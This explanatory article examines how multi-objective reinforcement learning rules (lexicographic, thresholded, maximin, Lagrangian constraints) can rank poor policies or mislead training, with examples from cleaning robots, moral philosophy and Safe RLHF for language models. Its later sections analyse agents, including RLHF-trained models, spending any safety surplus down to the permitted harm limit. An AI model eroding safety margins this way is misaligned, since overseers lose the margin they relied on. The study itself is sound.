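# How thresholded and maximin reward aggregation fails in reinforcement learning

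## Priorities, thresholds and minima as ways to combine rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by giving it numerical rewards for its actions and letting it find behaviour that earns more reward. The standard form uses a single reward. Most practical tasks have several objectives, and multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each. A cleaning robot might receive one reward for safety, another for cleaning the floor and a third for keeping quiet. One behaviour can then score higher on safety but lower on cleaning than another, so the designer has to supply an aggregation rule that ranks behaviours based on their totals for each objective.

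The obvious way to combine rewards is to take a weighted sum. Designers who worry that one reward will dominate the others instead rank the objectives by priority, stop counting an objective once it passes a threshold, or maximise whichever objective is lowest. These alternatives can all fail, each in a different way.

### Policies, returns and Q-values

A policy gives, for every state of the environment, the action the agent takes or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a widely used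 training method, estimates Q-values from experience and has the agent take the action with the highest estimate.

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the multi-objective version, in which the reward is a list of numbers rather than a single number. A policy π therefore has a return vector J(π) = (J₁(π), …, J_k(π)), where J_i(π) is the expected discounted total of reward i.

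Policies can always be ranked when each is scored with a single number, but often can't be when each has a vector of scores, one per objective. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and it is hard to think of a reason to prefer the dominated policy. If neither policy dominates the other, the vectors alone don't determine which is better.

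### What a weighted sum allows

A weighted sum ranks policies by w₁J₁ + … + w_kJ_k. It is convenient because the designer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives, which leaves a single-reward problem for ordinary algorithms. Sometimes it is also the right rule. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company whose objectives are kilos of different minerals, with market prices as the weights.

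A weight sets the rate at which one objective can be traded for another, but it doesn't limit the size of the trade. Suppose the cleaning robot's objectives have equal weights, and one policy returns 99.9 for safety, 50 for cleaning and 40 for quiet, a total of 189.9. A reckless policy with returns of 0, 150 and 45 totals 195, so it is preferred. If the weight on safety is doubled, the reckless policy needs about 95 more units of cleaning to come out ahead, which it can get if there is enough floor to clean. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one objective can end up very small under weights that looked sensible. Whether this happens depends on which return vectors are achievable, which nobody knows beforehand. Engineers therefore guess some weights, train, look at the behaviour and guess again, which Hayes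 and colleagues call "a semi-blind manual process".

A weighted sum can also miss a compromise, whatever the weights. The *Survey* gives an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With weights w and 1 − w, the better of the first two actions always scores at least 1.5, while the third always scores 1. If the agent must commit to one action, no choice of weights will make it pick the third.

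Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if a single reward depends only on the current state and action, any ranking of policies it reproduces is a weighted-sum ranking. Such a reward therefore can't reproduce priority orders or maximin, except in degenerate cases such as one objective being the lowest under every policy. The theorem concerns the whole ranking. A designer who already knows a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can write a reward that makes it optimal. But the rest of the ranking matters too, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy.

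### Four policies under each rule

Suppose the cleaning robot has only four policies open to it, with these returns:

| Policy | Safety | Cleaning | Quiet | Equal-weight sum | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 103 | 1 |
| P2 | 99.9 | 50 | 40 | 189.9 | 40 |
| P3 | 95 | 52 | 40 | 187 | 40 |
| P4 | 60 | 60 | 41 | 161 | 41 |

The equal-weight sum picks P2, and most owners of such a robot probably would as well.

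**Strict lexicographic order** compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break exact ties. Policy π₁ ranks below π₂ if some objective i has J_i(π₁) < J_i(π₂) while all higher-priority objectives are equal. With safety first, the rule picks P1, which gains 0.1 of safety over P2 but gives up 48 units of cleaning and 39 of quiet. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that under a lexicographic objective, an infinitesimal gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second. This property also makes the rule attractive for safety, since no amount of cleaning can make up for an accident.

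Designers can loosen the order with slack, an allowance for how far an objective may fall below its best attainable value. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as a series of cuts. The first cut keeps every policy within ε₁ of the best return on the first objective, the second keeps those within ε₂ of the best remaining return on the second objective, and so on. In the table, with a slack of 0.1 on safety and none on cleaning, the first cut keeps P1 and P2, and the second selects P2. With a slack of 5 on safety, the first cut also keeps P3, and the second selects P3 because it has the best return on cleaning.

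**Thresholded lexicographic order** sets a threshold τ_i for every objective except the last and treats all values above it as equal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, write the comparison with clipped values: the rule compares min(J_i, τ_i) objective by objective, in order of priority, and leaves the last objective unclipped. With thresholds of 95 for safety and 55 for cleaning, the four vectors become

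- P1: (95, 2, 1)
- P2: (95, 50, 40)
- P3: (95, 52, 40)
- P4: (60, 55, 41)

P1, P2 and P3 now tie on safety, and P3 wins because it scores highest of the three on cleaning. P3 has 4.9 fewer units of safety than P2 and 2 more of cleaning. The difference in safety doesn't affect the ranking because all 4.9 units were surplus, the part of a return above its threshold. P4 is the only policy to reach the cleaning threshold, but it ranks below the other three because it fell short on safety, which is compared first.

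Thresholds are easy to confuse with slack. Slack is set relative to the best attainable result, whereas a threshold stays at the value the designer chose, even if every policy meets it or none can. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, slack allows a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest possible, while a threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes.

The thresholded form entered reinforcement learning in 1998 with Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was a hungry ass standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal from the other, and being greedy it stays put and starves. Their way out was to count food only up to the critical amount that keeps the ass alive, as the minimum of that amount and the expected food eaten. Among policies that reach the critical amount, the one with the fewest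 stolen plates ranks highest. The cap is essential. Without it two policies would rarely tie on food, and the thefts would almost never affect the choice. (Smooth loss-averse functions, concave curves applied to each objective before summing, are a later way to weigh shortfalls heavily without such a sharp corner.)

**Maximin** scores each policy by its lowest objective, min_i J_i(π), and picks the policy with the highest score, without giving any objective priority. In political philosophy, John Rawls argued that people who did not know which share they would receive would prefer the arrangement whose smallest share is largest. Park and colleagues use maximin for fairness between objectives. In the table, it picks P4, whose lowest return is 41, compared with 40 for P2 and P3, even though P4's safety return is 35 lower than P3's.

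Maximin also requires all the objectives to be on a common scale, which the lexicographic rules do not. If safety is recorded out of 50 instead of 100, P4's lowest return becomes its safety return of 30, so P2 and P3 tie for first place.

**Leximin** breaks ties like that one by sorting each policy's returns from lowest to highest and comparing the sorted lists position by position. For example, *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) sorts (1, 4, 7, 1) into (1, 1, 4, 7). On the original scale, P4 still comes first. If P4 is excluded, P2's returns sort to (40, 50, 99.9) and P3's to (40, 52, 95), so P3 wins on the second-lowest value. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) builds the same kind of order in stages, starting with plain maximin.

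Maximin compares policies only by their lowest value, so it can rank a policy level with another that Pareto-dominates it. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) raises this objection and offers leximin, which it credits to the economist Amartya Sen, as the answer. Ties can be very common. The paper reports that 83% of the entries in a 2021 contest for text-search systems tied when scored by their worst result.

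### Averages and single episodes

The returns in the table are averages over many episodes. This follows the average criterion, under which the designer applies the rule to a policy's expected returns. The designer could instead use the per-episode criterion, applying the rule to each episode's returns and then averaging the results.

Suppose safety has a threshold of 95. Policy A returns 100 for safety in half its episodes and 90 in the other half, while policy B returns 94 every time. Under the average criterion A has a mean of 95, which meets the threshold, and beats B's 94. Under the per-episode criterion the rule clips first: A's good episodes count as 95, its bad ones still count as 90, and its score is 92.5. B keeps its 94 and wins. The average criterion lets the surplus from good episodes pay for the bad ones. In general, for an episode's return X,

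E[min(X, τ)] ≤ min(E[X], τ),

with equality only if the episodes all fall on the same side of the threshold.

The same thing happens with a minimum. With the earlier rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and one action per episode, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two actions earns (1.5, 1.5) on average. Applying maximin to average rewards therefore ranks it above an agent that always takes (1, 1). But the coin-tossing agent gets 0 on one objective in every episode, so its per-episode score is 0, compared with 1 for the other agent. For weighted sums the two methods give the same result, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

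The average criterion is called scalarised expected returns (SER), and the per-episode criterion is called expected scalarised returns (ESR). The choice between them depends on how outcomes affect the user. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones, so SER fits. If the commuter is fined for each late arrival, ESR fits. ESR also fits a patient choosing a treatment, who goes through only one episode. Most research has nonetheless used SER.

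Two criteria may be too few. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third, which applies the rule at every step and sums the results. Their example is a monthly rota for three workers who handle toxic substances. A heavy dose can injure a worker in a day, moderate doses over a month cause a different harm, and long-run average exposure causes a third. They argue that a responsible employer has to limit all three at once, and that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time.

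### A wrong rule and a missed policy

One possible reason a trained agent behaves badly under one of these rules is that the rule ranks the wrong policy first. If the owner wanted P2 but the designer chose strict lexicographic order, which ranks P1 first, better training will only produce P1 more reliably. Fixing this requires changing the rule, its thresholds or the rewards.

Even when the rule is sound, training may not produce the policy it calls for. Park and colleagues show this with the same one-state example, except that the agent now acts repeatedly and discounts at γ. Under the average criterion, the best maximin policy takes each lopsided action half the time, which earns 15 on each objective when γ = 0.9. One way to solve the problem is to search for the weights that make the best weighted sum smallest, and this search correctly returns equal weights and a maximin value of 15.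 The method fails when it reads a policy off the Q-values, because the two lopsided actions tie for the highest weighted Q-value. An agent that settles on either one earns 30 on one objective and 0 on the other, so its lowest return is 0 instead of 15. Park and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which brings the policy close to an even split.

Ordinary Q-learning can also fail in this way because, as Tercan and Prabhu note, the recursive equation it relies on does not hold for thresholded lexicographic order.

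A faulty rule and a failure of training can look identical, with the robot sitting in a corner while the floor stays dirty. A designer who can name a better policy and estimate its returns can tell them apart by applying the rule to both policies' return vectors, under the chosen criterion. If the rule ranks the trained policy higher, the rule is at fault. If it ranks the alternative higher, training missed a better-ranked policy, though the policy that the rule ranks highest may still be worse than the alternative.

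## Ranking objectives when the first one has no upper limit

Under strict lexicographic order, the cleaning robot in the example gave up 48 units of cleaning for 0.1 units of safety. Lower-ranked objectives only break exact ties, so their influence depends on how often exact ties occur.

In some tasks ties are common. If the first reward is 1 for reaching an exit, with no discounting and a deterministic environment, every route that reaches the exit returns 1, and the second objective determines which route is best. Adding a discount factor of 0.99 removes most of these ties. A 20-step route now returns about 0.818 and a 21-step route about 0.810, so an objective meant to reward reaching the exit now rewards reaching it as fast as possible, and the second objective only affects the choice among the shortest routes.

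Ties are rarer still when returns vary continuously, and the agent can always seek further improvement on an objective with no upper limit. The same is true when there is a limit but no policy attains it. For example, the chance of getting through a day without an accident can keep rising towards 1 but never reach it.

### Spending the whole budget on safety

Suppose a robot has 100 minutes of battery a day. It can spend each minute either cleaning one room or re-checking its surroundings. With no checks, its chance of having no accident that day is 0.99990, and each minute of checking adds 0.0000001. If it checks for s minutes,

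safety = 0.99990 + 0.0000001 × s, and cleaning = 100 − s.

Under strict order, any plan with s below 100 ranks below a plan with slightly more checking, so the best plan is s = 100. The chance of no accident rises to 0.99991, and the robot cleans nothing. Over 100,000 days, the checks prevent one accident on average and leave 10 million rooms uncleaned.

A weighted sum would give the same result only if one accident outweighed 10 million clean rooms. Under a strict ordering, that ratio is irrelevant because the ranking depends only on whether more checking helps at all. If each minute of checking helped a thousand times less, the robot would still clean nothing. A bigger battery would only lead to more checking. Better training wouldn't help, because the rule ranks this policy first.

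### Noise in the estimates

Even where true ties exist, an agent may fail to notice them. Suppose two actions are equally safe and one of them cleans more. The agent has only estimates of their safety, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. The chance that they fall within 0.01 of each other is

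2Φ(0.01 / 0.141) − 1 ≈ 0.056,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that treats estimates within 0.01 as tied would therefore compare the actions on cleaning only about 5.6% of the time. In the remaining cases the errors settle the matter, and half the time they favour the action that cleans less. If the agent requires exact equality, cleaning almost never counts.

The designer could widen the tolerance to about 0.28, which would recognise the tie 95% of the time, but an action that really is 0.28 less safe would then pass as tied about half the time. The designer could also collect more data. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, reaching the same 95% with a tolerance of 0.01 takes roughly 770 times as many samples. The rule is sound here, because it ranks the better cleaner first, but training fails to find the right policy.

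### Tiny probabilities and the continuity axiom

Standard decision theory gives each outcome a numerical utility and ranks gambles by expected utility. This works for anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, but strict lexicographic order breaks one of them, continuity. Martin Smith (2025) defines continuity in *How to Model Lexical Priority*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which B is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of A and 1 − p of C.

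Let A be a clean room and no accident, B a dirty room and no accident, and C an accident. Each score lists safety, which takes priority, and then cleaning, so A is (0, 1), B is (0, 0) and C is (−1, 0). A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected score of (−(1 − p), p). When p is below 1, the first number is negative, so the gamble ranks below B. At p = 1 it ranks above B, so no value of p makes the two equal.

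In Smith's example, a friend is getting a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy would fix it but carries a 0.00000001 chance of killing somebody. If avoiding deaths ranks above avoiding headaches, the drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so staying at home wins. It would still win if the drive could spare a million people a headache. Smith doesn't treat this as proof that the ordering is irrational, since many people think that no probability, however small, justifies risking a severe harm for a minor benefit, and that view is a reason to reject continuity.

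Gérard Debreu also showed in 1954 that, in general, no real-valued utility function can represent strict order. Suppose a function u gave higher numbers to higher-ranked return vectors (x, y). For each x, u(x, 1) would exceed u(x, 0), so some rational number would lie between them. The intervals for different values of x couldn't overlap, because a vector with a higher x ranks higher whatever its y. Every real number x would then have its own rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rationals.

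The problem goes away with finitely many policies, because a designer can number them from worst to best. If improvements in the first objective are always at least δ and the second objective varies by at most M, any weight above M/δ on the first objective also reproduces the strict order. If improvements can be arbitrarily small, every weight is too small for some pair of policies.

Another way to keep a single utility is to put a limit on the lower objective. Smith describes a version in which one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on towards −2, while a death has −2. A death is then worse than any number of headaches, but a one-in-100-million chance of a death lowers expected utility by only 0.00000002, so the drive to the pharmacy is acceptable. Smith objects that this gives different people's wellbeing different values, since the third person's headache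 counts for less than the first's.

### The critique of absolute priorities, and a reply

Moral philosophers ran into the same difficulty with theories that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) asked what such a theory requires when nobody can be sure whether an act is one it forbids. In their main case, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and shooting the skier is the only way to save them. The theory forbids killing an innocent person, but the skier may be setting off the avalanche on purpose, and so may not be innocent.

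In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the problem to any theory with a strict priority, and argued that every way of handling the probabilities goes wrong. One way is to let the higher priority win whenever there is any chance of affecting it. Huemer imagines a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any amount of poverty relief. Almost anyone given artistic training has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so art can use up all the money available for charity, as checking used up the robot's battery. If the priority instead applies only when the effect is certain, it will almost never apply.

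That leaves a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, which can produce contradictory advice. Suppose the donor ignores chances below 1%, and two artists each have a 0.9% chance of producing a masterpiece if they receive $10,000. If the donor considers each gift separately, both fall below the cut-off and the money should go to the poor. But the two gifts together have about a 1.8% chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists.

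Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, replied that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance when combined with the right decision theory. The argument is also a chapter of the thesis *Morality Under Risk* (2018), which uses the example of an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, where pedestrian safety takes priority over passenger satisfaction. Critics had often represented such a priority by giving a death infinite negative value. Every option with any risk of a death then has an expected value of minus infinity, so reckless options tie with careful ones. Lee-Stronach instead gives each objective a finite value and compares the expected values in order of priority, as strict lexicographic order does under the average criterion.

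That makes the riskier option worse again, but minute risks still settle the choice. Lee-Stronach illustrates this with the following numbers, in which the higher limit makes pedestrians much more careful:

| Option | Chance of careless pedestrians | Safety value if careless | Expected safety | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.001 | −1000 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 | −1 |

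The official should keep the limit because of a difference of 0.1 in expected safety, however much the passengers would gain from raising it. Lee-Stronach proposes dropping any possibility that is sufficiently less probable than its most probable alternative. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, careless pedestrians drop out of the first row and expected safety under the higher limit becomes 0, so the official should raise the limit.

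The drawback of this remedy is that it ignores improbable outcomes however bad they are, and here it leads the official to the option with the lower expected safety. Lee-Stronach answers that the cut-off should vary with the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available, and that the right cut-off is the one that gives the best expected results when followed as a rule. This makes sense for an official who can't investigate every far-fetched theory, but it is less convincing for a trained agent whose Q-values already average over rare outcomes, because ignoring them saves little computation.

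To deal with contradictory advice, Lee-Stronach has the official list every combination of circumstances (pedestrians careful all week, only on weekdays, only at weekends, or never) and apply the cut-off once to the whole list. This settles a single decision, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many in a row. If it ignores a 0.09% chance of an accident at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one accident is about 59%. The answer also depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. If the list separates accidents by location, a 1% chance of an accident can become a thousand chances of 0.001%, and the cut-off might then remove all of them. Martin Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable.

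### Learning a lexicographic policy

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and colleagues developed algorithms for learning policies when rewards are strictly ranked. The first kind keeps a separate table of Q-values for each reward. In each state, the agent starts with every action, finds the highest Q-value for the first reward and discards actions whose Q-values are more than a tolerance τ below it. It repeats this on the remaining actions for each later reward in order, then picks at random among those left. It also takes occasional random actions, which become rarer as training goes on.

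Suppose three actions have Q-values of (10, 1), (9.995, 8) and (9.5, 20). With τ = 0 the agent takes the first action, with τ = 0.01 the second, and with τ = 1 the third. The same filter applies during learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates a Q-value using the best action in the next state, while the lexicographic version uses the best action among those that passed the filters for the higher-priority rewards. Setting τ to zero gives the 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues.

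Skalse and colleagues proved that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.
- The tolerance is above zero but below the smallest difference between the true Q-values of any two actions in the same state, for every reward.

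Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 limit the first objective's return, but they don't create ties, so the robot would still use its whole battery on checking.

The last condition makes sense if it refers to the smallest difference that isn't zero. Taken literally, it rules out every tolerance when two actions tie exactly, because the smallest difference is then zero. When no actions tie, a tolerance that small leaves only one action after the first filter, so the lower objectives never affect the choice. Even under the nonzero reading, a designer rarely knows the smallest difference, and Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong". For any positive tolerance, they prove a weaker guarantee that, in the limit, the loss on each of the top two objectives is at most about τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, because the agent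 can give up a little at every step.

Tercan and Prabhu point out that a very small tolerance confines the method to strict order, so a designer can't choose to accept a slightly worse result on the first objective. Skalse and colleagues consider this strictness useful. A designer may want the safest possible agent without knowing how safe an agent can be in that environment, and strict order doesn't require a safety target.

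The second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second more slowly while holding the first near the level already reached. Each higher-priority objective has a weight that rises when the objective slips below that level and falls when it recovers. The allowed drop shrinks towards zero during training, and different learning rates let all the stages run at once. This method's guarantee is weaker because, depending on the underlying algorithm, it may settle on a policy that is better only than similar ones.

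Skalse and colleagues tested both kinds with safety as the first objective, running each algorithm ten times in each environment. One environment, GridNav, is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time. A neural-network version of the Q-value method learned the safest behaviour but earned no reward. The two methods that adjust the policy directly were less safe but earned the most reward. This looks like swamping, because a random move can put the agent on an unsafe square, so heading for the goal may always reduce safety a little. Strict order does rank the safer policy higher, even though it earns no reward, unless the difference in safety was noise or fell within the tolerance.

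A third environment, a car crossing a busy junction, gave the opposite result. Agents trained with every algorithm, including the lexicographic ones, had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing "gracefully", because the agent improves the second objective when the first is too hard. A designer who put safety first might be less pleased, because the car still crashes about as often as one driven at random. The second objective had some influence here only because training had made no progress on the first, so better training could remove that influence.

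They also found that learning time grows more slowly than the number of rewards in randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states. They measured how long the average reward took to settle. This measure provides little evidence about swamping, because the average reward could settle just as quickly for an agent whose lower-ranked objectives never affect its choices.

### Thresholds that no policy can reach

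Thresholded order becomes the same as strict order if no policy can reach the first threshold, because clipping then leaves every return unchanged. In the battery example, no plan gets above 0.99991, so a threshold of 0.99995 has no effect and the robot spends every minute on checks. A designer may wrongly believe that the threshold leaves time for cleaning. An unreachable threshold further down the list has the same effect on every objective below it.

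### Caps, tolerances and set-points

The direct remedies all change the first objective so that more policies tie on it. The simplest is to cap it at a reachable value. If the robot's safety counts only up to 0.999905, every plan with at least 50 minutes of checking ties, and the best of them cleans 50 rooms. Safety above the cap then counts for nothing, which causes other problems. A cap also reduces the problem of noise. With the earlier error of 0.1, if two actions have true values 0.3 above the cap, both estimates will be above it about 99.7% of the time, and clipping makes those estimates exactly equal. If the true values are right at the cap, this happens only 25% of the time, so it helps to set the cap comfortably below what the agent can achieve.

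A tolerance of 0.000005 below the best attainable safety gives the same plan, 50 minutes of checking and 50 clean rooms. The cap and the tolerance lead to different plans when sensor quality changes. If worn sensors lower every plan's safety by 0.0001, no plan can reach the cap and the robot goes back to checking all day. If better sensors raise every plan's safety by 0.00005, the robot meets the cap without checking and cleans all 100 rooms. With the tolerance, it cleans 50 rooms in both cases. A cap therefore suits a designer who can name a level that is safe enough, while one who knows only how small a loss would be acceptable is better off with a tolerance.

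A tolerance is harder to choose when estimates are noisy. It has to be larger than the typical error, or the agent won't recognise ties, but smaller than any loss of safety that matters. If the error is larger than that loss, no tolerance works and the agent needs more data. Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best Q-value when the scale of the rewards is unknown. The permitted loss then grows with the objective's value, without limit if the objective has none, and is almost zero when the values are near zero.

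Tolerances also make the choice depend on actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose τ = 1 and two actions have values of (9.2, 5) and (8.5, 9). Both pass the first filter, and the agent takes the second action. If a third action with values of (10, 0) becomes available, the filter rises to 9 and removes (8.5, 9), so the agent switches to (9.2, 5). An overestimate of one action's safety can cause the same switch. A fixed cap avoids this problem because it doesn't move with the highest value.

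A set-point rewards closeness to a target, for example with −|temperature − 21|. It suits objectives for which too much is as bad as too little, and it stops the agent from pushing the temperature higher and higher. Under a strict ranking, it doesn't prevent the first objective from swamping the others, because the agent will still use any amount of electricity to reduce an error from 0.002 degrees to 0.001. For the other objectives to influence the agent's choices, the designer has to treat a range of temperatures as equally good, such as everything between 20 and 22 degrees.

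## Setting thresholds and what agents do once they are met

A reachable cap on safety lets the robot clean, but it also lets the robot give up any safety above the cap. In the four-policy example, with a safety threshold of 95, the rule ranked P3 above P2, giving up 4.9 points of safety (from 99.9 to 95) for 2 points of cleaning. It would have ranked P3 higher even if the cleaning gain had been 0.02 points.

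Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the points measure. If safety is the percentage of days without an accident, P2 has accidents on 1 day in 1,000 and P3 on 50. An owner who picked 95 as a rough idea of "safe" would be unhappy with P3, but an owner who had calculated that the job needs exactly 95 would prefer it.

### Why surplus disappears

Training keeps changes that raise the score. While safety stays above its threshold, lowering it doesn't reduce the score, so any change that lowers safety and improves cleaning raises the score, even if safety falls a lot and cleaning improves only a little. Safety keeps falling until it reaches the threshold or until lowering it further no longer improves anything else.

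Constrained optimisation has a precise version of this argument. Tercan and Prabhu observe that when a policy can meet every threshold at once, the priority order stops mattering. The task is then to maximise the last objective while keeping each of the others at or above its threshold. With only safety and cleaning, one can put a price λ on safety and maximise

J_clean + λ(J_safety − 95).

At the best solution, λ × (J_safety − 95) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. If λ is above zero, safety is exactly 95. If safety is above 95, λ is zero, so lowering the threshold would not let the robot clean any more. In the four-policy table, any λ between about 0.23 and 0.41 units of cleaning per unit of safety ranks P3 first. A higher λ would rank P2 first, but the condition rules out P2 because its safety is above 95.

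The condition assumes that the agent can mix policies at random, which lets it use up a surplus exactly. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein give an example with two routes to a goal in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. The upper route has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower route has costs of 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the best policy takes the lower route 30% of the time, which uses all the slack and reduces the expected second cost to 0.7. If the agent has to pick a single route, it must take the upper one and leave the slack unused, because the lower route's first cost exceeds the slack.

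### How training pushes costs towards the limit

Research on constrained reinforcement learning usually states safety as a cost with an upper limit, so the surplus is the amount by which the cost stays below the limit. Many methods, called Lagrangian methods, multiply the cost by λ, subtract it from the reward and adjust λ during training. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers treatments for sepsis and acute low blood pressure, uses the standard update:

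λ ← max(0, λ + η(c̄ − c_limit)),

where c̄ is the mean cost in recent experience and η is a step size. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, a mean cost of 30 raises λ by 0.05, and a mean cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. A low cost therefore weakens the penalty, and the agent pursues reward until the cost rises again. The multiplier stops moving only when the mean cost equals the limit or when λ has fallen to zero.

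The relative sizes of the upward and downward steps in λ determine how often the agent ends up breaking the limit. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raised λ by 0.01 after an episode that broke the limit and lowered it by 0.01 after any other episode. Those steps cancel out when half the episodes break the limit. To cancel out at a 5% violation rate, the upward step would have to be 19 times the downward one. The paper reports that agents trained with the equal steps reached the goal safely less often in the first phase of training than agents trained with its usual update.

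*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song et al., 2026) describes the exact response of an ordinary multiplier λ as all-or-nothing. For a fixed policy cost, the best λ is the largest allowed value if the cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. Updating λ in small steps softens this response, but the penalty then lags behind the cost, and both can overshoot.

Language models are trained similarly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model learns from scores that imitate human judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF, introduced by Dai and colleagues, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises helpfulness under a limit on average harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same formulation and chooses λ by minimising a function whose slope is the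 harm limit minus the expected cost. If the expected cost is below the limit, the slope is positive, so the minimisation reduces λ.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt. The risky one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the bland one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The original model gives each answer half the time, and training multiplies each probability by exp(reward − λ × cost) and rescales. With no penalty, the trained model gives the risky answer 88% of the time. With a limit of 0 on the average cost, the solution is λ = 1, and the model gives the risky answer half the time. A λ of 2 would cut that to 12%, but the method doesn't raise λ above 1 because the limit is already met.

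*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty to avoid oscillations. The penalty applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. Below the limit, the update does not discourage increases in cost, so this design also gives the model no incentive to keep a surplus.

### Do trained agents stop at the limit?

The theory and the update rules both predict that costs will end up at the limit when reward and safety conflict, but the measured results are much less consistent. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for hitting hazards. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In their main comparison, they trained two Lagrangian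 methods three times on each of eight tasks, four navigation and four locomotion, and tested every final policy for 100 episodes.

None of these 16 average costs was close to the limit of 25. Five were between 1.6 and 8, and the other 11 were between 45 and 548. Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks, a multiplier doesn't guarantee that the agent meets even the average limit. Their tests also used each policy's mean action, whereas training samples actions at random, so a policy at 25 in training could score differently in the test. Yu and colleagues used a smoother multiplier and had more success, meeting the average limit in all six settings they report. This doesn't show that their agents stopped at the limit, though, because the costs could be well below it.

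The evidence from language models is also indirect. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters under five limits on average harm, from 0 down to −12, where lower is safer, and checked the average on a large set of held-out prompts. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Their own method, HC-RLHF, which adds a margin during training, met all five, so the limits that Safe RLHF missed were attainable. Each limit was tested only once and the result was recorded only as pass or fail, so the experiment doesn't show how close the Safe RLHF models were to their limits.

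These results give good reason to predict surplus exploitation from the rule, but that prediction describes current agents poorly. A cost of 50 under a limit of 25 suggests that training failed or that no policy can meet the limit. An agent that incurs a cost of 24.9 for hardly any extra reward is following the rule.

### Measurement error and margins

Suppose the robot's measured safety is exactly at the threshold of 95, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. With no other information about the policy, its true safety is below 95 about half the time. A margin above the threshold would make this less likely, but the rule gives the robot no reason to keep one. If the designer raises the threshold by 3.3 (1.65 standard deviations), a policy measured at 98.3 has only about a 5% chance of having a true safety below 95.

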